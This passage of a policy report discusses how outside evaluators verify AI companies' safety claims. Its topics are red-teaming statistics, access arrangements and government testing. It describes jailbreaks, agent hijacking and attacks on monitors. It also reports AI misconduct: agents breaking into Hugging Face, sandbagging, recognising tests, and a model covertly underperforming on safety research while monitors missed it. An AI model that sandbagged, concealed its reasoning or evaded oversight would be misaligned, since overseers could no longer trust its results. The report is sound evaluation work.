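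If 0.5% of attempts succeed, a test of 300 independent attempts would find no successful attacks about 22% of the time. The competition's attempts were not independent, though, and a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. The analysis found five families of attack that worked across models and scenarios with little change, and in four of them a single person had contributed every example. A team of ten without anyone like that might have judged the model much safer. Several models also began to fail faster after between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants had found an approach that worked and were reusing it.

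The competition's results probably overstate the danger in some respects, because participants could see the whole conversation they were attacking and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers seldom have that information. But CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* draws the same lesson as the 2025 study, that security tests have to keep changing because attackers change their methods.

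More attempts alone don't solve this. In another test, 6,000 prompt-injection attempts failed, and the formula would put the upper bound on the success rate at 0.05%. The software developer Willison (2026) warned that these failures gave no guarantee against someone with a more sophisticated approach. The figure is still useful because many attackers copy what they find online, and a model that resists known attacks will stop most of them.

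### Error bars on test scores

Claims about ability often rest on benchmarks, for which companies report a score and perhaps an error bar. The width of that bar depends on what the score is meant to represent. NIST's guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the similar questions the test might have included.

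If a model always gets the same 50 of 100 questions right and the other 50 wrong, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, with no error bar, since another run would produce the same score. Its generalized accuracy is much less certain, because a different 100 questions might have included more easy ones. The 95% interval for it runs from about 40% to 60%, and running the same questions again wouldn't narrow that interval. If a model instead has an even chance of getting each question right, one run gives an error bar of about 10 points either way, but running each question ten times reduces it to about 3, for both kinds of accuracy.

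Real models fall between these extremes. NIST gives the example of two groups of reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged about 83%. On one group, the models were more consistent when asked the same question again but varied more from one question to the next.

AI 800-3 advises evaluators to state which accuracy they mean, choose a statistical model that fits, and disclose its assumptions. The common method, which divides the spread of the scores by the square root of the number of questions, makes the error bar too wide for benchmark accuracy. The method is valid for generalized accuracy, though running each question several times can narrow the error bar. Keller and colleagues also demonstrate a generalized linear mixed model, a type of regression that gives each question its own difficulty and each AI model its own ability. On data from 22 frontier models and three benchmarks,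 this method produced the narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy, but it requires more assumptions.

Safety claims are nearly always about the wider set of questions. Attackers of a browser agent would not limit themselves to the 129 scenarios in Anthropic's test, so the 2.3% bound is more relevant than the observed zero. For the same reason, a clear difference between two models on a benchmark may not show that one is better in general.

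The guidance is about benchmarks, so it would need some adapting for red-teaming. An evaluator could give each tester a skill level, just as the mixed model gives each question a difficulty. This would replace the guess about ρ with an estimate, if at least some attacks succeeded. It still wouldn't cover attacks unlike any in the data.

### Trials with people

Uplift studies have the same problem of small numbers, at a much higher cost per observation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial in a biology laboratory. Over eight weeks in 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus frontier models from three companies.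 The people who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five without them (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. This result does not show that the models gave no help, because it is compatible with the models cutting the completion rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

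The trial seemed large enough when the researchers planned it, because they expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish. Far fewer did, so there were few completions to compare. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of finishing, raising the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect. By the standard formula, a trial would need roughly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

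A null result can be informative if the interval excludes any effect large enough to matter. This trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 didn't make novices ten times as likely to succeed, but weak evidence that they didn't make them twice as likely. Before a trial begins, a company should therefore state the smallest effect that would change its decision.

Researchers can also learn more from the same people by recording partial progress. The group with the models got further on 21 of 22 monitored steps, and a pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated the improvement at about 1.4 times, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison, but it suggests a modest benefit.

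The finding also applies only to the models available at the time. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reported on transcripts from the trial. The models had often given wrong advice on a planning step that needed no laboratory skill, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. A company that cites the 2025 trial as evidence about a new model is relying on an imprecise result about older models.

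Control groups that work without AI are becoming harder to recruit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much AI speeds up software developers, but more and more of them refused to take part because they didn't want to work without it. This probably biased the estimated benefit downwards, according to *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). In a later METR pilot, everyone had AI, but some used Fable 5 and others the older Opus 4.6 (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight.

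That design is practical and useful for measuring how much a new release adds. It can't measure the help that both models give compared with having no AI. If a company compares each model only with the one before, a series of small increases could add up to a large one that wouldn't appear in any single study. For dangerous skills, an evaluator should insist on at least an occasional comparison with people who have no AI.

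### Numbers to require in every report

The company chooses how to present its results, so an evaluator should ask for the counts behind any percentage. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of weaknesses in safety testing, recommends setting the number of attempts in advance and reporting results at several points along the way, which prevents a company from picking the most flattering one. A report on red-teaming should give:

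- the number of attempts planned, made and excluded, the rule for stopping, and the number of earlier rounds on versions that the company then patched
- successes as a share of attempts and as a share of targets, for each setting, after one attempt and after larger numbers such as 10 and 100
- the number of testers, with each one's attempts, hours and successes, and how many attempts were near-copies of others
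- the share of known successes that the grader caught, and how many examples that figure rests on
- a 95% interval, or an upper bound if nothing succeeded, with the assumptions behind it
- separate results for existing attacks and for attacks developed against this model, with the hours spent on developing them

An uplift study should also report the size of each group, the tools the control group had, how many people dropped out, and the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect.

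With these numbers, the company could replace "robust" with a checkable claim. Ten testers made 30 attempts each, and a grader that catches about 80% of successful attacks found none. Assuming a correlation of 0.1 among each tester's attempts, attacks of this kind could succeed up to 4.8% of the time.

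## Getting access to models, records and staff

The 4.8% bound depends on the company's own counts. An evaluator who has only the report can redo the arithmetic, but has to trust the company about how many attempts there were, what the graders saw and which version the testers attacked. An evaluator with access to the model and the logs can check these facts. More access supports stronger conclusions, but it also exposes more material that a thief or competitor would want.

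### From the public product to the weights

An evaluator with an ordinary customer account can test the product as sold. A jailbreak that works there proves that the safeguards can fail, whatever the company claims, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that they hold. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that limits on how often customers can query a model may prevent evaluators from running enough tests for useful statistics. Because customers get access only when a model is released, this testing also comes too late to prevent a bad release.

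An evaluator who gets the model before release can find a problem while the company still has time to fix it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys companies' safety practices, that outside assessors of its o3 model received early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training, and comparing several can show when a behaviour appeared. OpenAI also notes that an agent's performance depends partly on the tools and software around the model, so an evaluator testing an agent needs details of those too.

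Evaluators need enough time as much as they need access to the model. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, whereas the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In a week, evaluators can run existing tests, but they can rarely design new ones or rerun those that went wrong.

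An evaluator who has access to a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed can tell whether the model is unable to do a task or is refusing to do it. The evaluator can also turn the filters off one at a time to see which of them stops the attacks. If nearly all the protection comes from one filter, a jailbreak that defeats it would leave the product with almost no protection.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but customers often see only a summary. The raw reasoning may show whether a model failed because it misunderstood the question or because it was sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on purpose. It may also show that the model suspected a test. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, raised the concern that Sonnet 4.5 might have shown low rates of deception because it was aware of being tested. But models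 don't always write down what drives their answers, so innocent-looking reasoning is weak evidence. With transcripts of the 300 attempts from the company's own tests, an evaluator can also count near-copies and regrade a sample.

The next step in access is permission to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the evaluator's own examples. A little fine-tuning can remove refusals or bring out a skill that prompts did not, so it gives a more reliable estimate of the most the model can do. Some companies let customers fine-tune their models, and anyone can fine-tune a model with published weights. Testing these models without fine-tuning omits something that an ordinary attacker could do.

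A company can also make rare events easier to measure by revealing the probability that the model assigns to each possible next word. If a model gives a particular prohibited answer once in 100,000 runs, an evaluator would need about 300,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With the probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance of that answer directly. However, the calculation covers only one wording of the answer, and a model can give the same prohibited help in many different words.

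With access to the weights and internals, evaluators can observe a model's activations, the numbers it computes between question and answer. They can also attack the model by changing those numbers directly, without needing a clever prompt. In research on open models, such attacks have exposed harmful behaviour that prompting had not revealed. Activations may also contain signs of sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. Charnock and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model.

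In 2024, audits mostly relied on black-box access, in which the auditor can only send queries and read the answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors who could see a model's internals would be able to attack it harder and understand it better, and that documents, code and training data would help them choose what to test. They also wanted auditors to disclose what access they had, since a clean result means little without that information. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defended black-box access as a minimum for every audit, because queries produce direct evidence about the system. The two arguments are compatible, because querying the model is the most basic test but an auditor who does nothing else will probably miss a good deal.

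### Records, staff and internal use

Testing the model won't answer some questions about the company, such as whether an earlier test gave a worse result, who decided that a failed attack didn't matter, and whether the company's monitors cover all the places where its staff use the model. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees.

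Such access is also the only way to examine how a company uses a model before releasing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may have used a model to write code and run experiments for months before an evaluator receives the finished version.

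Evaluators with access to companies' internal systems have already found faults in them. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, later did the same at OpenAI and also found new vulnerabilities. Tests of the models alone would have missed these faults.

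Records can also change an evaluator's verdict on a company's written case. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that its models posed very low catastrophic risk through automated research. After seeing non-public material, METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic gave METR a private version of the August edition and extensive other data for *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed this time that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

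### The least access for each kind of claim

An evaluator needs much less access to disprove a company's claim than to support it. The table gives the rough minimum access needed for each kind of claim.

| Claim | What would disprove it | Least access that could support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ability: the model can't do the task | One success on any version, even the public product | A version without safeguards, with its raw reasoning and realistic tools, plus fine-tuning if attackers could do that too |
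| Safeguards: attackers of a stated kind can't get the output | One success by such an attacker against the product as sold | The version customers will use, a version without safeguards for comparison, and transcripts of the company's tests |
| Tendency: the model rarely misbehaves unprompted | Logged incidents above the stated rate | Logs and raw reasoning from a large amount of realistic work, including internal use, and staff who can explain what the monitoring covers |

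For the company with 300 failed attempts, the minimum is therefore access to two versions of the model and a set of transcripts. The evaluator could do without the weights. Claims about how a model tends to behave are the hardest to check because most of the evidence is in the company's records of its own use of the model. A model may behave well when a situation looks like a test, so the evaluator can't easily replace those records with new tests.

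### What the Center gets now

The Center has testing agreements with five American companies. It signed the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in 2024. Those agreements have since changed to fit the Trump administration's directives, according to a Politico report cited in UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026). In May 2026 the Center announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which provide for testing before release and for joint research. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models.

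The Center's access has sometimes gone well beyond queries. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Center and UK AISI details that help attackers find weak points, including the design of the safeguards, known vulnerabilities and the scores that filters assigned to particular messages. Both also got several versions of the filters to test. This access is close to what the table requires for a claim about safeguards.

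The public can't read the agreements, so it is unclear whether the Center can count on such access. Outsiders can't tell whether a company must provide a version with reduced safeguards or may choose to, or how many days of testing the Center gets. The agreements may also differ from company to company on raw reasoning, fine-tuning, internal records and how either side can withdraw. If they do, the same finding of "no serious problems" at two companies could rest on very different evidence.

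Because the agreements are voluntary, a company could cooperate for years and then stop just before releasing its most dangerous model. Unless Congress makes access compulsory, the Center could do little except announce that it hadn't tested the model.

### What private evaluators got in late 2026

Some private evaluators now work inside the companies. In September 2026 frontier companies committed to giving outsiders "employee-like" access to training, testing and deployment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the commitment but warned that it might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if companies ignored their findings. The arrangements that followed vary considerably.

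Anthropic's access arrangement is the broadest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, and named SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. According to Syzov's Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"* (2026), the METR team's six members have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

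The right to redact can still deprive readers of important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR described what was missing where it could, and warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. That was honest, but readers can't judge between those interpretations themselves.

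OpenAI chose narrower assignments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the scope of three of them:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. It gets checkpoints, training data, monitoring records and conversations with researchers.
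- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. METR sets its own priorities within that run.
- Goodfire will analyse the internals of models, which seems to be the kind of access that no outsider had to a closed model in January. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some.

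The fourth assessor, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, has six weeks on site to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. Its staff get raw reasoning, many transcripts and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides what to grant, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models, and OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the unredacted findings.

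Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. Apollo's rules on using information from staff appear stricter than METR's at Anthropic. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.

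Mowshowitz is glad that OpenAI made these arrangements but argues that they fall short of chief executive Sam Altman's September pledge of employee-level access. Transluce likewise calls its own pilot "not comparable" to such access. A narrow assignment can still produce strong evidence if the question is narrow too. For example, one of the claims Apollo will assess is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and monitoring records are the right place to look for such attempts. But OpenAI's assessors are less likely to find a problem that nobody thought to include in the assignment than METR's staff at Anthropic, who might hear about one in casual conversation.

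### AVERI's levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels", which give readers a short way to tell how much an outside assessment can establish. The paper was led by AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Access and duration | What it can detect | What it can miss | Cost |
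|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several versions, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents, for weeks or a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in safeguards | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Some model internals, samples of logs, safety documents and interviews, for months | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results | Problems in areas not sampled, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
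| 3, high | Full internals, and authority to examine any system or decision, for years | Most concealment, and major training runs that the company didn't disclose | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous checks, including of hardware, and unannounced inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, even about fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

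The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor has to trust the company. At level 1, the auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. At level 2, the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and checks that the audited model is the one customers get. Level 3 adds enough access to catch most lies, and level 4 would be suitable for verifying a treaty between rivals who expect each other to cheat.

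Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 2 could be achieved by mid-2026, and that levels 3 and 4 might follow in 2027 with investment in the necessary technology. METR's arrangement at Anthropic looks like level 2 with some features of level 3. Transluce's pilot has level 2's access to documents but not its duration. There isn't enough public information to place the Center's work on the scale.

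Each of AVERI's levels describes a whole assessment, so a level alone can't settle a particular claim. A level 1 audit may be enough to show that a model can write exploits if the auditor can test a version without safeguards. A level 2 audit could still miss a dangerous tendency if the auditor sampled the wrong logs. The table of claims is a better guide to what to request, and the levels are more useful for explaining to Congress how much to trust the findings.

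### Theft, trade secrets and delay

Companies have good reasons to limit access. A model without safeguards is a capable hacking assistant for the evaluator and for anyone who steals the evaluator's password. Charnock and colleagues note that even the probabilities a model assigns to possible next words can reveal parts of its design. Attackers also target evaluators. METR reported that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys, which was for public models, and later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

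The usual reply is that evaluators can study the weights without possessing them. A company can keep the model on its own servers and let evaluators run certain operations remotely, including some that read or change the model's internals. It can give evaluators temporary accounts and log everything they do. For the most sensitive work, evaluators can come to the company's offices and use its machines, as METR and Transluce have agreed to do. Someone could still memorise a secret or photograph a screen, but stealing a whole model would be much harder.

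On-site work creates a different problem, because a company that owns the machines may be able to see the evaluator's tests. It could then train the model to pass them. Government evaluators may also have questions that they can't show to a company at all, such as ones based on classified knowledge of weapons. They need protection for their tests as much as the company needs it for its model. (The government's own secure facilities could help, if companies were willing to bring their models there.)

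Privacy-preserving tools aim to protect both the company's model and the evaluator's questions. One method puts both in a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer chip that hides its contents even from the machine's owner. The enclave releases only the results that both sides agreed to share. Brundage and colleagues report that the nonprofit OpenMined has tested software for this with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia's H100 chips, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. The Center has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, according to NIST.

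The technology suits a fixed set of secret questions better than a red-team exercise, in which people read each answer and adapt. It is also not yet efficient enough for large computations, and it requires both sides to be online at the same time. For the next year or so, on-site work and remote access to company servers are more realistic ways to assess a frontier model.

Trade secrets are harder to protect than weights because people carry them in their heads. An evaluator who has worked at three companies could pass on a training method without meaning to. Companies considering a merger face the same problem and use "clean teams", whose members may see a rival's confidential data but take no part in decisions where it would give an advantage. An evaluation organization can similarly divide the work so that few people see everything. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality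 and keeps the most restricted within small internal groups.

Precautions like these make secrecy a poor reason to refuse an evaluator access. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. The evaluator of the 300 attempts could then treat the claim as unsupported if the company won't show the transcripts.

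Companies in a race probably object most to delay. Twenty business days is most of a month, and Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after about ten weeks. Engineers also have to spend time setting up accounts and answering questions. Standard contracts and a permanent liaison would save some of that time, and Charnock and colleagues suggest lighter access for minor updates. Evaluators can also start testing checkpoints while training continues, but the model may change before release, so the company would need to leave a few days at the end for them to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

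## Repeating the company's tests and adding new ones

An evaluator with access to the model can rerun some of the company's tests to catch mistakes in what the company reported. The evaluator can then run tests that the company didn't, which can reveal problems that even an accurate report leaves out.

### Choosing which results to repeat

A long system card may contain hundreds of results, far too many to repeat in a few weeks. The evaluator should start with the few that the release decision depends on. If a company chose lighter safeguards because the model scored below some threshold, the evaluator should rerun that test in full. It should also repeat the 300 failed attempts if they were the company's reason for calling its safeguards robust.

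The evaluator can check the rest by taking a random sample, without telling the company in advance which results it will include. Let w be the share of results that are wrong, perhaps because someone tested an old version, miscopied a figure or trusted a faulty grader. If the evaluator rechecks k results:

chance of finding at least one wrong result = 1 − (1 − w)^k

If 10% of the results are wrong, an evaluator who rechecks 10 at random has a 65% chance of finding at least one error, and rechecking 22 raises the chance to 90%. If only 2% are wrong, rechecking 10 gives an 18% chance, and reaching 90% requires rechecking 114. Random checks are therefore a good way to detect a report with many errors, but they can easily miss a single false figure.

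The formula assumes a long report. If a report has 40 results and four are wrong, 10 rechecks have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the four. The formula also assumes that a recheck always exposes a wrong result, but two noisy measurements can agree by chance. If rechecks expose only 70% of wrong results, the chance of finding at least one with 10 rechecks falls from 65% to 52%, and the evaluator needs 32 rechecks to reach 90%. Even if 22 rechecks that never miss a wrong result find none, the 95% upper bound on the share of wrong results is still about 13%.

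Some studies are too expensive or slow to repeat. An automated benchmark may take an afternoon of computing time, but an eight-week laboratory trial with 153 people would take months to organise. For such studies, the evaluator can recalculate the totals from the raw data and regrade a random sample of the records. This catches errors in counting and grading, but not flaws in the study's design.

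### From the first rerun to an agreed result

The evaluator should first test the same version of the model that the company tested, using exactly the same settings. If the results match, the evaluator's set-up probably works like the company's. If customers received a different version, the evaluator should then repeat the test on that version. Changing the version and the settings together would make it hard to tell which one changed the score.

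The next step is to try harder to draw out the ability, for example with more computing time. When UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on hacking tasks, scores kept rising up to its limits of 50 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per attempt on narrow tasks and 100 million on simulated networks. Higher limits would probably have produced higher scores. An outside evaluator could also run tests that the company missed. OpenAI reported in its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 that infrastructure problems kept it from running six of the 40 challenges in one hacking benchmark.

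The evaluator then adds attacks that the company did not try, using the company's transcripts to find what its testers overlooked. If all ten testers attacked through the chat window, for example, the evaluator might concentrate on files, web pages and the software around the model.

The Center's results may differ from the company's by chance. Suppose the company reports 300 failed attempts, and the Center makes 300 attempts of the same kind and succeeds three times. Those successes prove that the safeguards can fail, but they don't show that the company misreported its results. If both teams had the same true success rate, all three successes would fall on the Center's side about one time in eight, but chance would not plausibly explain thirty successes.

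The two teams can look for that explanation by exchanging transcripts, running each other's set-up and regrading each other's results. The cause may be something simple, such as a shorter time limit or a missing tool. If they still disagree, the evaluator should report both results and the unexplained difference.

If the company fixes a fault, someone has to test the fix on the final version, a step that is easy to skip in the rush before a launch. UK AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, a single method that defeats the safeguards across a class of requests. It worked on every malicious hacking query that OpenAI had provided. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it supplied prevented UK AISI from verifying the final ones. OpenAI reports that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity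 jailbreaks from separate external campaigns. That is good evidence that they stop those jailbreaks, but UK AISI might have found a new one with another six hours of testing.

### What government testers have found

The best-documented example of the Center finding a fault is from July 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the Center's attack on ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer and browser for its user. The team had early access to the product and later tested the released version. It found two software vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked them. The team then combined them with agent hijacking, and the attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it would have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites they had logged into. OpenAI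 fixed the problem within one business day of the Center's report.

The Center's team included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents. People who knew only conventional software security might have found two vulnerabilities that seemed harmless and looked no further.

UK AISI worked with OpenAI for longer, starting in May 2025. It attacked the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse. The teams met about once a week. UK AISI sent more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, OpenAI changed its software, enforcement and filters in response, and UK AISI attacked again. By the end, developing a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned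 an ordinary attacker before they succeeded.

OpenAI had reason to publish a success story, and outsiders can't tell whether less flattering findings stayed private. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that both companies described security improvements resulting from the Center's work, but it gives no numbers.

The card for GPT-5.5 reports tests by both governments. The Center tested a version close to the released one and another with fewer refusals. It found no broad increase in biological abilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 without refusals. GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on hacking benchmarks, but experts who probed it by hand saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex.

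OpenAI published no scores from the Center, but it reported UK AISI's scores in some detail. With five tries at each expert-level hacking task, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5%, compared with 71.4% for GPT-5.4, although the margins of error overlapped. GPT-5.5 also completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts. These numbers are much easier to compare with later results than the word "marginal" is.

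The Center publishes more about Chinese models. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose weights anyone can download, on cloud servers with the developer's recommended settings (CAISI, 2026). To rule out errors in its set-up, it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. It committed to its overall set of tests in advance and ran nine benchmarks in five fields. Two of the nine used non-public material, so the model was unlikely to have trained on it.

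The model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, according to DeepSeek's figures, but the Center put it about eight months behind the frontier. It scored close to Claude Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond (90% against 91%) but well below it on PortBench, the Center's private test of rewriting programs in another language (44% against 60%).

DeepSeek may have reported every score correctly. The model looked strong on the tests DeepSeek selected and weaker on others, so an evaluator who repeated only DeepSeek's tests might have confirmed its account.

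The eight-month figure is also uncertain because it depends on which benchmarks the Center chose and on giving the five fields equal weight. The Center estimated the model's hacking score from only part of the hacking benchmark. It used the same general-purpose agent software for every model, which makes the comparison consistent but may suit some models better than others. The score it reproduced came from answering questions, so the match doesn't show that the agent software worked well. Reproducing one of DeepSeek's agent results would have been a stronger check.

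The evaluation could inform buyers and officials, but it couldn't lead to a fix in the copies that people had already downloaded.

### The Center's absence from later cards

Transformer reports that the mid-2026 cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several UK AISI findings and none from the Center. If that is right, the card for GPT-5.5 suggests a possible reason. The card describes both institutes testing the model's hacking ability, but only UK AISI testing its safeguards against being used for hacking. Testers find jailbreaks by testing safeguards, so if the institutes divided the work the same way for later models, the Center would have had no jailbreaks to report, however good its staff. The 2025 attack on ChatGPT Agent shows that the Center can find vulnerabilities when it looks for them.

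The Center may also have had findings that it could not publish. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped the Center from publishing model assessments. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 card afterward, on July 9. The halt doesn't seem to have covered every model, because NIST lists a later assessment of GLM-5.3, which came out in August. It is unclear whether officials also restricted what American companies could say about the Center's tests.

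The absence leaves readers of those cards with no American government finding to weigh against the company's, though the Center may still have run tests and found faults. The Center could clear this up by publishing a list of the models it has tested, the kind of test it ran on each, and the number of findings it sent to the company, while keeping the findings themselves private.

### What only a government can add

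A company's chemists know the published literature. A weapons scientist at a national laboratory may also know at which steps past weapons programmes failed, and so be able to tell whether a model's answer supplies missing knowledge or merely repeats a textbook. Intelligence agencies know which parts of an operation foreign hackers find difficult. The Center worked with government partners on the biological tests of GPT-5.5, which examined whether the model could help experts in hypothetical national security scenarios.

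Secrecy makes such findings harder to use. Company engineers without a security clearance can't see the question that produced a dangerous answer, so they may struggle to reproduce or fix the problem. The public can't check the result. The Center would need cleared staff at each company, or an unclassified test close enough to the secret one to guide a fix.

Government testers can also use the same tests to compare rival companies' models. For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), UK AISI and CAISI disabled system-level safeguards on American models and compared them with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

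One test involved 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. The best American models turned an average of 20 into exploits that could run any code the attacker chose, while Kimi K3 turned none into such exploits. In a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, the best American models reached step 28.5 on average, and Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average. Separate system cards could have supported this comparison only if the companies had used the same tests, limits and settings.

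The assessment was preliminary. Kimi K3's overall hacking score came from a single benchmark because of how the testers had to host the model. In a simulated network with no active defenders, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

### Models that recognise tests

All these comparisons assume that models perform normally when tested. A model may instead deliberately underperform (sandbagging), or it may recognise the test and behave better than usual.

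Apollo Research's tests of GPT-5.5 show how hard it is to rule out sandbagging, where a model deliberately scores below its ability. In one test, the model had an incentive to score below 50% but scored 99.6%, so it apparently didn't sandbag. However, in 52% of those samples, its written reasoning showed moderate or strong awareness that this was a test of alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. None of the samples without the incentive showed this awareness. The score therefore can't show whether the model had no tendency to sandbag or avoided it because it recognised the test.

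Models also seem to be recognizing tests more often. Across Apollo's tests, 22.1% of GPT-5.5's samples showed this awareness, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of graded items when told the work was safety research, and about 16% on matched tasks described as capabilities research. The model didn't disclose the difference, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore weaker evidence of good behavior than it used to be.

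Evaluators still have several useful checks:

- They can rely on successes, since sandbagging can hide an ability but can't create one.
- They can fine-tune the model on a few good answers. If its score then rises by much more than such brief training could teach it, the original score was probably too low.
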